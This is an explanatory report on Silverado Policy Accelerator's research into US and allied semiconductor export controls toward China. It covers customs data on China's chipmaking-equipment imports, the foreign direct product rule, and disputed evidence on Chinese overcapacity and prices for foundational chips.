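# Silverado Policy Accelerator's research on semiconductor export controls toward China

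## Silverado and the export controls it studies

Silverado Policy Accelerator is a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on trade, national security, energy and cybersecurity. Dmitri Alperovitch and Maureen Hinman launched it in February 2021 to advance "American prosperity and global competitiveness", and it argues openly for US interests. Since October 2022 it has tracked the export controls on semiconductors (computer chips), the rules that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan use to limit which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China.

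Most of this research concerns semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) and the older kinds of chip that Chinese factories make with it. AI chips from Nvidia and its rivals, the subject of much of the public debate about export controls, are a minor part of Silverado's work. It discusses them mainly because it thinks Chinese dominance in older chips would give Beijing a way to retaliate against controls on the newest ones.

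Alperovitch, the chairman, comes from computer security. He is a co-founder and former chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, according to the National Security Institute's profile *Dmitri Alperovitch*. His colleagues who study chips have worked mostly in trade policy, according to Silverado's staff pages for Sarah Stewart, Andrew David and Paige Graham. Stewart, the chief executive, is a trade lawyer who worked for the Office of the US Trade Representative and then led Amazon's policy work on trade and export controls. David, who heads research, managed projects at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies imports and industries. Graham, a senior research analyst, joined as a fellow in 2023. They work from customs records, company accounts and published prices, which are typical sources for trade specialists.

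The work began with an episode of the podcast Geopolitics Decanted in October 2022, the month of the first sweeping US controls. In *How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector*, Alperovitch and Stewart interviewed Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce who had overseen export controls. The episode summary describes the new measures as "now crippling" Chinese chip companies and calls them some of the most important steps Washington could have taken to deter an invasion of Taiwan.

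A year later, Silverado had turned its attention to what the controls did not cover. *Foundational Fabs*, which David, Stewart and three co-authors published in October 2023, argues that China was using state support to dominate older chips, a "largely uncontrolled" part of the industry. This position is compatible with the earlier one, since a rule can cripple makers of advanced chips without affecting other chipmakers. But Silverado has built on the second position, and its later papers refer readers to *Foundational Fabs* for recommendations.

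Silverado then published a series on China's purchases of semiconductor manufacturing equipment. David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, covered imports up to the end of 2023. Silverado's midyear update (2024), published under the same title that September, covered imports through July, and Graham and David's spring 2025 edition covered all of 2024. A February 2026 infographic, *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*, gave the 2025 total as $51.1 billion.

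In March 2025, Silverado also gave written testimony on the US Trade Representative's Section 301 investigation into China's policies on older chips. Section 301 investigations can lead to tariffs. In June, Stewart (2025) gave testimony, titled *Dominance by Design*, to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. David and Graham have since turned to an earlier stage of the supply chain, publishing a report in October 2026 on wafers of silicon carbide, a material for chips that handle high power.

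### How fabs make chips, and with whose machines

Engineers design a chip in specialised software. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. For each layer, a deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of material. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that coating. A chemical developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine, usually using plasma, cuts the pattern into the film underneath. At some stages, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and a furnace heats the wafer to settle those atoms in place. Inspection tools check for defects along the way. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. Another plant, often in another country, then cuts the wafer into chips, packages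 them and tests them.

A fab needs every one of these machine types, so a government that controls even one type has leverage over the whole production line. Fabs also need a steady supply of parts because, as Stewart points out, the machines require frequent maintenance. Controls on components and technical help would therefore affect equipment already in China.

Lithography gets the most attention because it largely determines how small the features on a chip can be. Most production uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced chips call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. China cannot buy them, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H24 Chip Equipment Purchases Exceed Taiwan, Korea, and US Combined* (2024), though ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron gained the most from its purchases of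 other equipment. Fabs can partly work around the lack of EUV through multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine to print finer features than one exposure allows, but this is slower and wastes more chips.

Companies from a handful of countries sell nearly all of this equipment. According to Stewart, firms headquartered in the United States earned 47 percent of the industry's revenue in 2022, Japanese firms 26 percent and EU firms 18 percent. This combined 91 percent share explains why the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to join its export controls, and why it could not restrict the supply alone.

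However, a company's headquarters does not reliably show where its machines are made. Stewart writes in a note that American plants produced only $13.8 billion of semiconductor machinery in 2022, when the world market was $108 billion. David and Stewart found that Singapore was China's largest source of chemical vapour deposition machines in 2023, while Japan and Malaysia led in plasma etching and the Netherlands led in lithography. American companies with factories in Singapore and Malaysia probably made some of the machines from those countries, and a control that covered only exports from the United States would miss them.

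### Advanced and foundational chips

The industry sorts chips by "node", a number in nanometres that once measured a physical feature of the transistor but now works more as a name for a generation of technology. Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space. Silverado calls chips at 28 nanometres or larger *foundational*. Others call them "legacy" or "mature", but David and Stewart reject those words because they suggest that the chips matter less and that nobody is still improving them.

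Older generations of chips go into cars, medical devices, household electronics, military communications and missile guidance. They account for about three-quarters of capacity at foundries, the fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. A product built around an advanced chip nearly always needs foundational ones as well, for instance to manage its power supply or read its sensors.

The US government's October 2022 rule sets a different threshold. It treats logic chips, such as processors, as advanced when they use the newer transistor designs of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, and it has separate thresholds for memory. Chips at 20 or 22 nanometres fall between the two definitions, so "not advanced" in US law and "foundational" in Silverado's papers don't cover exactly the same chips. This makes little difference to Silverado's argument.

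### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Until 2022 the United States mostly controlled chip exports to China company by company. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration put firms such as the telecoms maker Huawei on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, keeps this list. Sellers need a licence to supply the companies on it.

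The rule that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 restricted technologies across all of China. David and Stewart identify its four targets as supercomputers, advanced computing, advanced-node chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that, in practice, the rule kept the leading AI chips out of China and American equipment out of Chinese fabs that made advanced chips.

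Under the equipment half of the rule, BIS lists certain machines by their technical specifications, and those need a licence for any buyer in China. Whether other machines need a licence depends on what the buyer's fab produces. An American company needs a licence to send an ordinary etching tool to a fab that makes 14-nanometre processors, but generally not to send the same tool to a fab that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars.

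Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell China equipment that their American competitors could not. In January 2023 the United States reached an agreement in principle with both governments to control shipments of certain advanced equipment. In March, Japan announced restrictions on 23 types of semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and they took effect in July. The Dutch measure followed in September and requires a licence to ship advanced equipment, including DUV lithography machines, outside the European Union. Companies can still ship this equipment if the Dutch government grants a licence, so the measure's effect depends on how many applications the government refuses.

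BIS published three more rules in October 2023, which took effect in November. The rules covered AI chips that Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the 2022 limits, and they specified the equipment controls in more detail. David and Stewart say the rules were meant to tighten the earlier restrictions and reduce circumvention.

### The foreign direct product rule

US export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the United States and American-made goods that change hands abroad. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends it to some foreign-made goods. The rule applies if a product is made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is, and if the product is going to a country, company or use that the regulation names. The seller then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whatever the seller's nationality.

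Huawei was the test case for the version of the rule that BIS adopted in 2020. If Huawei designed a phone processor and ordered it from a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry would need US permission to deliver it because its production line includes American tools. This would apply even if no American company took part in the sale and the chip never entered the United States. Wolf, Silverado's podcast guest, told *The New York Times Magazine* that this "subjected all semiconductors on the planet to American law", because every foundry uses at least some US tools. *An Act of War*, a note from CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Wolf worked, reproduces the remark.

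The October 2022 controls extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to advanced computing. For chipmaking equipment, Washington negotiated with its allies first and did not use the FDPR until December 2024. The order matters because the FDPR lets the United States claim jurisdiction over Dutch or Japanese machines that contain American technology, even if that means overriding an allied government's decision about its own industry.

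### US rules since 2023

BIS has since tightened the equipment rules and alternately loosened and tightened those on AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, in December 2024 it applied the FDPR to SME, added controls on DUV lithography, multi-patterning and tools used for both older and advanced production, restricted high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on) and put 140 more Chinese entities on the Entity List. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced in August 2025 that a handful of foreign companies would lose their right to send equipment to China without licences. BIS had earlier made Nvidia seek a licence to sell China the H20, a chip tailored to the earlier limits, but that same month it approved the sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President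 Trump said he would allow the H200 as well, for a 25 percent fee. Under the rule that followed on 15 January, described in Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026), BIS now reviews applications for chips up to that level case by case instead of presuming refusal. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective on the 19th, against getting round the controls by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes foundries check unapproved chip designers more strictly. The H200 licences were still in place on 2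 December 2026, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described withdrawing them as something a tougher administration might do next.

### What the rules left open

David and Stewart said in March 2024 that the United States and its allies restricted certain advanced SME, but that companies could still export most equipment to China, including the equipment for foundational chips. Fifteen months later, with the December 2024 rule in force, Stewart still called foundational chips "largely unregulated". She compared US policy to stopping China from making carbon fibre while letting it corner the world market in aluminium.

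The Congressional Research Service, which has no proposals of its own to promote, broadly agrees. In August 2025 it listed what China could still obtain, including equipment and tools, technology for older chips, materials, and training for Chinese staff. The December 2024 controls on tools used for both older and advanced chips do reduce this access. They also address a weakness in any rule that depends on what a fab makes, since many machines can make either kind of chip and a buyer's plans can change after delivery.

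It is harder to say how wide the opening is. David and Stewart do not quantify "most". Customs statistics classify machines by function, so a deposition tool that needs a licence can share a code with one that does not. Import totals alone therefore cannot confirm the claim, which rests on a reading of the rules.

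## What customs data show about China's equipment imports

Silverado's four import analyses are based on customs records, which show how much equipment reached China, when it arrived and where it came from.

### How Silverado counts the imports

Customs services classify goods under the Harmonized System (HS), whose codes share the same first six digits worldwide. No single code covers chipmaking equipment, so David and Stewart combine six codes that mainly cover it.

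| HS code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Machines that make silicon crystals and wafers |
| 8486.20 | Machines that build circuits on wafers, such as lithography, deposition and etching tools |
| 8486.40 | Machines that make photomasks (the stencils for circuit patterns), package chips or move wafers around |
| 8486.90 | Parts and accessories |
| 9030.82 | Instruments that test wafers and chips electrically |
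| 9031.41 | Optical instruments that inspect wafers, chips and photomasks |

The dollar values of China's imports under each code come from Global Trade Tracker, a database of national customs records. Countries can add their own digits after the first six, and China's eight-digit codes are detailed enough to distinguish between types of machine. Two of them cover lithography. Code 8486.20.31 is for "step and repeat aligners", which expose a wafer one small area at a time, and 8486.20.39 is for other machines that project or draw circuit patterns.

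David and Stewart then check China's figures against mirror data, the exports to China that other countries report under the same six codes. For 2023 the totals are nearly equal, at $42.5 billion of imports and $42.3 billion of exports.

The six codes also cover machines for making solar cells and parts for machines that make flat-panel displays, and they omit some chipmaking equipment that customs services file under other codes. David and Stewart acknowledge both errors but don't estimate their size. Solar equipment is probably a small part of the total, because Chinese companies are the largest makers of it and have little need to import it. The total also includes $244 million of goods that China had exported and then brought back in 2023.

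The import total also includes machines that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC bought for their factories in China. *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*, an analysis of the 2023 data by the economics newsletter Apricitas, describes how these foreign companies negotiated lasting permission to equip those factories.

### Growth before and after the controls

The table sets Silverado's import totals beside China's share of world spending on chipmaking equipment, as measured by the industry association SEMI.

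| Year | China's equipment imports ($ billion) | China's share of world equipment spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.8 | 16% |
| 2017 | 13.8 | 15% |
| 2018–19 | about 22 a year | 20%, then 23% |
| 2020 | 26.9 | 26% |
| 2021 | 38.6 | 29% |
| 2022 | 35.0 | 26% |
| 2023 | 42.5 | 34% |
| 2024 | 49.2 | 42% |
| 2025 | 51.1 | 37% |

Imports rose by about $40 billion between 2016 and 2025, and almost 70 percent of that increase came by 2021, the last full year before the October 2022 rule. The boom therefore began before that rule, although earlier US measures against companies such as Huawei may have encouraged Chinese chipmakers to buy equipment. Imports fell by 9 percent in 2022, rose by 21 percent in 2023 and have set a record every year since.

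Graham and David report 17 percent growth for 2024, while the published totals give 16 percent. Growth of 17 percent would require a 2023 total of about $42.1 billion. A small downward revision to the customs data would explain the difference, and excluding goods that China re-imported would account for much of it.

TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives $47.07 billion for 2024, about 4 percent less than Silverado's figure, presumably because it covers a slightly different set of codes. Both figures come from Chinese customs, so their agreement shows only that the choice of codes makes little difference to the total. The mirror data are a better test of the Chinese records because other governments collect that data.

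China's share of the world equipment market, shown in the last column of the table, fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) nevertheless cites the 37 percent share as a sign that China's expansion "continued". The share fell because China's spending was flat at about $49 billion while the rest of the world's grew by 27 percent, based on the regional figures in Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026). Taiwan's spending rose by 90 percent, which SEMI (2026) attributes to demand for AI and high-performance computing.

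China's 2025 imports also exceeded SEMI's figure for its total spending, even though spending should include Chinese-made machines as well. The two figures evidently measure different things. SEMI compiles the amounts that its members and those of its Japanese counterpart bill customers, so it may miss some Chinese toolmakers. Silverado's codes cover solar machinery and goods whose sales those members may not report. Dividing imports by spending would therefore not give the foreign share of China's market.

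Spending figures also extend past the end of Silverado's import series. TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026* puts China's spending in the first quarter of 2026 at $10.99 billion, up 7 percent from a year earlier but only 30 percent of the world total. In March, TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) described imports as still growing, though more slowly.

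### The surge of late 2023

China imported less equipment in the first half of 2023 than a year earlier, but imports then jumped. Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* cites Bloomberg's count of Chinese customs data, which puts imports at $18 billion for January to July 2023, down from $21.6 billion in the same months of 2022. If Bloomberg and Silverado counted roughly the same goods, China imported more than $24 billion in the last five months of 2023, at nearly twice the earlier monthly rate.

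Lithography accounted for most of the growth in 2023. According to Apricitas, imports under the code for other pattern-projecting machines rose by more than 270 percent that year, to over $7 billion. The increase of about $5 billion was roughly two-thirds of the growth in all equipment imports. The Netherlands supplied 85 percent of imports under this code by value, with 176 non-EUV machines averaging over $30 million each.

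The timing fits a rush to buy equipment before the controls tightened. Japan's restrictions took effect in late July and the Dutch ones in September, but the Dutch government let companies deliver already approved equipment until the end of the year. Apricitas concludes that this rush accounted for much of the buying. Asia Business Daily's *Preparing for Western Sanctions... China Imports Record-High Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment in June-July* gives the same explanation for a rise of more than 70 percent in June and July, before the Dutch controls took effect.

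However, customs data record when machines arrive, but companies order them long in advance. Apricitas itself says that most of the equipment arriving at the time had been ordered the previous year. A Chinese fab that received a Dutch machine in October 2023 may have ordered it before the Netherlands announced its controls in July. In that case, the deadline would have affected the delivery date more than the decision to buy.

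China's equipment imports kept rising in 2024, which suggests that the earlier buying was more than a one-off rush, since that should have left a dip. China imported almost $26 billion of equipment in the first seven months of the year, 44 percent more than in the same months of 2023, according to AJOT's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record 26 billion this year*. ASML had expected its Chinese sales of some mid-range equipment to fall by 10 to 15 percent in 2024. China's share of ASML's shipments was 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 39 percent in the fourth, and 49 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2024, according to Wccftech's *ASML, AMAT Among Firms That Sold Record $26 Billion Chip Equipment*. AJOT reports that ASML's second-quarter sales to China consisted of older systems that no rule restricted.

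So the Dutch deadline cannot explain the whole boom. Stockpiling might explain part of it, because American, Dutch and Japanese officials were working on further restrictions in 2024 and Chinese buyers had good reason to expect them. TrendForce's *China's Import of Chip Making Equipment Hit New High This Year* (2024) attributes the record to both stockpiling and demand for older chips. Customs records don't show whether a machine is sitting in a warehouse or running in a new fab, which can be determined only from data on what the fabs can produce.

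### Suppliers and shipping routes

Japan was China's largest supplier in 2023, with $11.1 billion, followed by the Netherlands with $7.5 billion, Singapore with $6.9 billion and the United States with $5.9 billion. The same four countries led in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, imports grew fastest from countries outside the usual top five, rising by 28 percent, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator.

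Silverado Policy Accelerator reports that the US share of China's equipment imports fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2025, while the total grew almost fivefold. Imports from the United States therefore rose in value from about $2.5 billion to about $4.6 billion over the decade, though they have fallen since 2023.

Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* gives a much lower figure for 2025, about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Spare parts may account for the difference, because a count limited to finished machines would exclude them and the United States was China's largest supplier of them in 2023.

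On either figure, customs data greatly understate what American companies sell. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest US toolmakers, earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. An analyst told Nikkei Asia that American toolmakers have been expanding production in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside the United States. In 2025 China's equipment imports from Singapore rose by 17 percent to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The falling US share largely reflects where American companies build their machines.

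Comparing China's import data with Singapore's export data shows another problem with taking the supplier list literally. In 2023, Singapore reported about $9.0 billion of equipment exports to China, but China reported about $6.9 billion of imports from Singapore. Freight and insurance cannot explain the $2.1 billion gap, because import figures usually include those costs and export figures usually do not, which should make China's figure the larger one.

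A likelier explanation is that the two countries record trade differently. China generally attributes an import to its country of origin. Singapore's export figures can include goods made elsewhere that only passed through. If a factory in Malaysia sends an etching machine to China through Singapore, Singapore may record an export to China while China records an import from Malaysia.

David and Stewart infer that some of Singapore's exports and some of the $2.4 billion that Hong Kong reported are probably re-exports of this kind. Malaysia, the Netherlands and the United States together reported exporting about $2.6 billion less to China than China recorded importing from them. This gap supports the inference, since one would expect it if some of their machines had travelled through a third port.

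Differences in classification or timing could also produce gaps, and none of this is evidence of smuggling. Companies have ordinary reasons to ship through regional hubs, and most of the equipment needs no licence. But an official who relied on Dutch or American export statistics could see that a machine was shipped to Singapore without learning that it later went to China.

### Which chips the machines will make

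Silverado attributes the imports to China building more foundational fabs. Its analysis of the 2025 data takes the record total and rising Chinese production of equipment as a sign that this capacity kept growing. The customs codes can't establish that, because many of the machines can make either older or advanced chips.

There is good evidence that some of the equipment goes to advanced production. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML sold most of its immersion lithography systems to China in 2024. These deep ultraviolet machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and with multi-patterning they can make chips well below 28 nanometres. Export controls blocked sales of the machines to particular Chinese companies but allowed sales to other Chinese buyers.

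SEMI says Chinese chipmakers' spending in 2025 went to mature chips and "select advanced capacity". TechInsights also links the imports to advanced processes, and finds that the imports are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. According to Nikkei Asia, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong want to expand production at the 7 or even 5 nanometre level to supply Chinese designers of AI chips, while the memory makers CXMT and YMTC are starting their largest expansions so far.

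Most of the imported equipment may well be for making older chips. But an unknown and perhaps growing share is for advanced logic and memory, and Silverado's account of the 2025 figures omits this. If that share is large, the import data suggest that the controls are less effective than Silverado implies, since the rules are meant to prevent China from making advanced chips.

### Chinese-made machines

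Import statistics also exclude the equipment that China makes for itself. Stewart puts the equipment revenue of 19 listed Chinese toolmakers at $3.2 billion in 2021 and $9.1 billion in 2024. That revenue nearly tripled while imports grew by 27 percent, so its share of the two combined doubled from about 8 percent to 16 percent. This is a rough measure because the revenue leaves out unlisted companies and may include sales abroad, and some of the imports are parts that Chinese toolmakers could have built into their own machines.

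Other estimates show a similar trend. In June 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯 (2026), in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”*, reported figures from the research company MIR for wafer-processing machines. Chinese suppliers' share of purchases by value rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025, and in etching it reached 37 percent. This has hurt Japanese companies' sales in China, which fell by a combined 12 percent at five large toolmakers in the year to March 2026, their first decline.

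The South Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, puts the Chinese share at about 23 percent of new purchases but 35 percent of installed equipment. It is odd that the installed share is higher, since Chinese suppliers are still gaining ground. Perhaps the installed share counts machines, the purchase share counts money, and Chinese machines are cheaper.

The controls are only one cause of this growth. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China's state chip fund, the Big Fund, invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, years before Washington seriously restricted equipment for Chinese fabs. But it also reports that US sanctions and a recent worldwide equipment shortage have since sped up the switch to Chinese machines.

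Lithography is the main exception. According to Nikkei Asia, only ASML and Japan's Canon and Nikon can make commercially viable machines, and lithography was still China's largest category of equipment imports in 2025. For other tools, the 4 percent growth in imports that year probably understates how fast China was equipping its fabs. If Chinese toolmakers keep gaining market share, imports could level off or fall while the country's capacity keeps growing, so a lower import total would be weak evidence that the controls were working.

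## Capacity, price and ownership data on China's older chips

Silverado Policy Accelerator worries about China's equipment imports because of how it expects the new fabs to affect the chip market. *Foundational Fabs* (2023) and Stewart's 2025 testimony describe the same sequence. The Chinese state pays for fabs that private companies would not build. Those fabs can make more foundational chips than the world wants, so Chinese companies cut prices to win customers. American and allied competitors lose sales and stop investing. Eventually the competitors' customers depend on China, and Beijing can threaten to cut off their chip supply.

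That threat connects older chips to the controls on advanced ones. If Washington tightened its limits on AI chips, Beijing could withhold the cheap microcontrollers (small processors that run a single device) that American carmakers need until Washington backed down. Stewart takes her comparison with carbon fibre and aluminium from Alperovitch's April 2024 opinion piece in *The Washington Post*. Aluminium is less sophisticated than carbon fibre, but far more products depend on it.

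### State money and new fabs

The evidence for state support is strong. Stewart counts over $50 billion of share purchases by the first two phases of China's Big Fund, another $47 billion planned for the third and about $45 billion from provincial funds, as well as cheap land and tax breaks. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, from May 2024, puts subsidies over the previous decade at more than $150 billion. The state may earn something back on its share purchases, so the true subsidy is smaller than the sums invested.

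The ownership figures are of limited use. Stewart reports, from the corporate database WireScreen, that Chinese government bodies own more than 80 percent of CXMT and more than 90 percent of YMTC. Both companies make memory, which Silverado Policy Accelerator leaves out when it says that China leads the world in foundational chips. Stewart names state bodies among the main owners of SMIC and Hua Hong, the two largest Chinese foundries, but gives no percentages.

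China clearly leads in capacity. Stewart cites a June 2024 SEMI forecast that China would have 30 percent of the world's fab capacity at the end of 2025, or 10.1 million wafers a month compared with Taiwan's 5.8 million. The forecast covers chips of every generation and apparently includes fabs that foreign companies run in China. For older chips alone, Rhodium Group estimates that China had 31 percent of production at the end of 2023, up from 17 percent in 2015, and cites a TrendForce forecast that it will have 39 percent of capacity by 2027.

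Older chips make up a larger share of the chip industry's volume than of its value. *Foundational Fabs* projected that they would account for 70 percent of the whole industry's capacity from 2023 to 2027, slightly less than their share of foundry capacity. But a wafer of older chips sells for a few hundred dollars, according to Rhodium Group, while a wafer of the most advanced chips sells for $20,000 or more.

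Analysts disagree about how hard Chinese chipmakers are pushing to expand. Rhodium Group found that from 2015 to 2022 Chinese foundries invested far more relative to their sales than foreign competitors did. *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (Ebrahimi 2024), a memo for the French institute IFRI, says Chinese chipmakers spend less than the global average on capacity and more on research. The two sources may be comparing different companies. Rhodium Group's sample includes newcomers such as Nexchip, which inflates the ratio because it built fabs before it had much to sell.

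### Is China building too much?

Stewart's main figure for overcapacity is a forecast that by 2027 the supply of chips at 22 and 28 nanometres "will exceed demand by 230 percent". She gives no source beyond "industry data". Taken literally, the forecast means fabs could make 3.3 times as many of these chips as buyers wanted, and would run at about 30 percent of capacity on average. Even state-backed companies would probably stop adding capacity well before that point.

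The title of her chart, "Worldwide Increase in Foundry Capacity and Demand", suggests another reading, that the 230 percent compares growth in capacity with growth in demand. Suppose both start at 100, and capacity grows by 33 while demand grows by 10. The increase in capacity is then 230 percent larger than the increase in demand, yet the fabs still run at 83 percent of capacity, slightly above the roughly 80 percent that Rhodium Group gives as the industry's ideal. If both grew faster in the same ratio, the surplus would be larger. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how serious the problem is, so it is a poor basis for policy until Silverado publishes the numbers behind it.

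Utilisation rates, the share of capacity that fabs are using, don't settle the matter either. Rhodium Group examined the rates reported by SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip and called the evidence "inconclusive" because those rates were moving towards the world average. Ebrahimi goes further than Rhodium Group did, citing the same research as a sign that Chinese fabs cannot meet Chinese demand. By contrast, Hutcheson's *China's IC Market Flooding*, written for TechInsights, describes a glut and collapsing prices in China and puts world utilisation for older chips well below 80 percent.

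Ebrahimi mainly argues that China is "decoupling from, not flooding" the world market. Customers in China accounted for 47 percent of SMIC's sales in 2017 and 80 percent in 2023. But a customer's location does not show where a chip ends up, because a Chinese factory may put it in a washing machine and export the machine. CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, a November 2024 commentary by Andreas Schumacher, quotes a European chip executive who said that about half of the products shipped to China leave again for Western buyers. Ebrahimi also expects Western companies that lose Chinese customers to sell their chips elsewhere and push prices down there. So he and Silverado disagree mainly about how the harm would reach Western chipmakers.

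Schumacher reviewed the main studies of 2024 and found no consensus. He estimates that a full demand forecast would need to cover about 80 uses of chips. Supply is also hard to count because some Chinese fabs are inefficient or mothballed. In one of the studies, Bernstein Research calculated that China would need about four more years of spending at the 2023 rate to meet its own demand for older logic chips.

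Stewart concedes that extensive data on overcapacity are "not readily obtainable" and points instead to China's record in other industries. Chinese steelmakers kept adding capacity after the 2008 financial crisis while competitors cut back, and China now has about half of the world's steel capacity and more than half of its aluminium capacity. She sees the same pattern in solar panels and batteries, and points out that China's industrial plans set market-share targets, which companies can meet only by displacing competitors.

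The steel precedent is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it fits the simplest chips best. Rhodium Group notes that a manufacturer can swap one supplier's power or analog chips for another's fairly easily, whereas replacing a microcontroller means reworking the software and the product around it. Makers of cars and medical devices also have to qualify each new part, which slows switching.

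### Prices

Stewart says that comprehensive price data are not public and describes her evidence as anecdotal. It comes from several stages of production.

| Product | Period | Chinese price compared with competitors' | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips, some products | 2022–23 | 20 to over 30% lower | *Foundational Fabs*, from published prices |
| Foundry wafers | 2024 survey | 10% lower at the median | Commerce Department survey |
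| One company's microcontrollers | May 2024 | 75% lower | Trade press |
| CXMT's DRAM memory | Early 2025 | 20 to 30% lower, or more | Trade press |

The Commerce Department figure is the most systematic. BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, published in December 2024, draws partly on information from 22 chip suppliers that use Chinese foundries. Where they could compare prices, 72 percent of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese foundry. Stewart applies this percentage to "products", but BIS counted wafers, so the 10 percent price gap applies to wafers, not finished chips. A foundry charges a chip designer for each wafer, and the designer then pays for packaging and testing and adds a profit margin. If the wafer makes up half the cost of a chip, a 10 percent discount on the wafer cuts that cost by only 5 percent. Cheaper wafers alone therefore cannot explain discounts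 of 30 percent on finished chips, and the rest would have to come from thinner margins, cheaper packaging or subsidies to the designers.

Stewart's silicon carbide example exaggerates the price gap. She compares the $1,500 that the American company Wolfspeed charged for a wafer two years earlier with a current Chinese price of $500. Prices were falling across that market over those two years, which explains part of the difference.

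Low prices also have causes other than state support. In July 2024 Caixin Global (2024) described a price war among Chinese makers of older chips after US sanctions limited their access to advanced chips and equipment. By February 2025 SMIC had record revenue but much lower profits, which the trade newspaper DIGITIMES linked to the same competition. If the controls pushed Chinese companies towards older chips, they helped cause the low prices that Silverado blames on subsidies.

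Chinese companies make the same complaint about American ones. SemiMedia reports that Chinese industry groups alleged in an anti-dumping case that prices of certain American chips sold in China had fallen by more than 50 percent and that US companies held 41 percent of the market. These groups are an interested party, much as American chipmakers are when they make claims about China.

Chinese microcontroller makers have since begun to raise prices, DIGITIMES reported in January 2026. Cmsemicon led the increases, raising some prices by 15 to 50 percent and citing tighter supply. Scarcity in 2026 makes a forecast of an enormous surplus in 2027 less plausible, though chip markets can swing quickly from shortage to glut.

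### Lost sales and American dependence

Silicon carbide is Silverado's clearest case of a competitor losing market share. Wolfspeed's share of the silicon carbide wafer market fell from 53 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2024, when two Chinese companies, TanKeBlue and SICC, each had 17 percent. Wolfspeed told US trade officials that customers were pressing it to match Chinese prices.

Chinese foundries had a very small share of the wider American market when BIS surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products and had combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion. At least two-thirds of the companies' products probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry, but such chips made up only 2.8 percent of all the chips by number and 1.3 percent by value. These figures are estimates because 44 percent of the companies could not tell whether they used any such chips.

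Trade figures show a similar contrast between number and value. The United States imported $2.1 billion of semiconductors directly from China in 2024, which was 5 percent of its semiconductor imports by value but 34 percent by number. The shipments contained over 15 billion items at an average of about 14 cents each. Only 1.6 billion were integrated circuits, and most of the rest were simple parts such as diodes and single transistors. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* (2025) finds the same pattern worldwide, where China exported almost three times as many semiconductors as Taiwan in 2024 but Taiwan led by value.

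Stewart argues that direct imports understate American reliance because many Chinese chips arrive inside finished goods. She is right about the customs data, but the BIS survey covered chips inside products and still found a share below 3 percent.

The claim that Chinese expansion discourages investment elsewhere has better support. Some suppliers told BIS that they could find no foundry outside China willing to take their orders. The US chip industry's association, SIA (2025), reported that many companies without their own fabs feared a shortage because too few investors were building foundries for older chips outside China. The historian Chris Miller told the House Select Committee on the CCP that he considers this deterrent to Western investment the most serious economic effect of Chinese subsidies.

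### Leverage over advanced-chip controls

A small market share can still give China leverage if buyers have no substitute. The average car in the BIS survey contained more than 1,700 chips, and during the pandemic one missing chip could stop an assembly line. Suppliers reported that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them. They were already using other foundries as well for another 41 percent.

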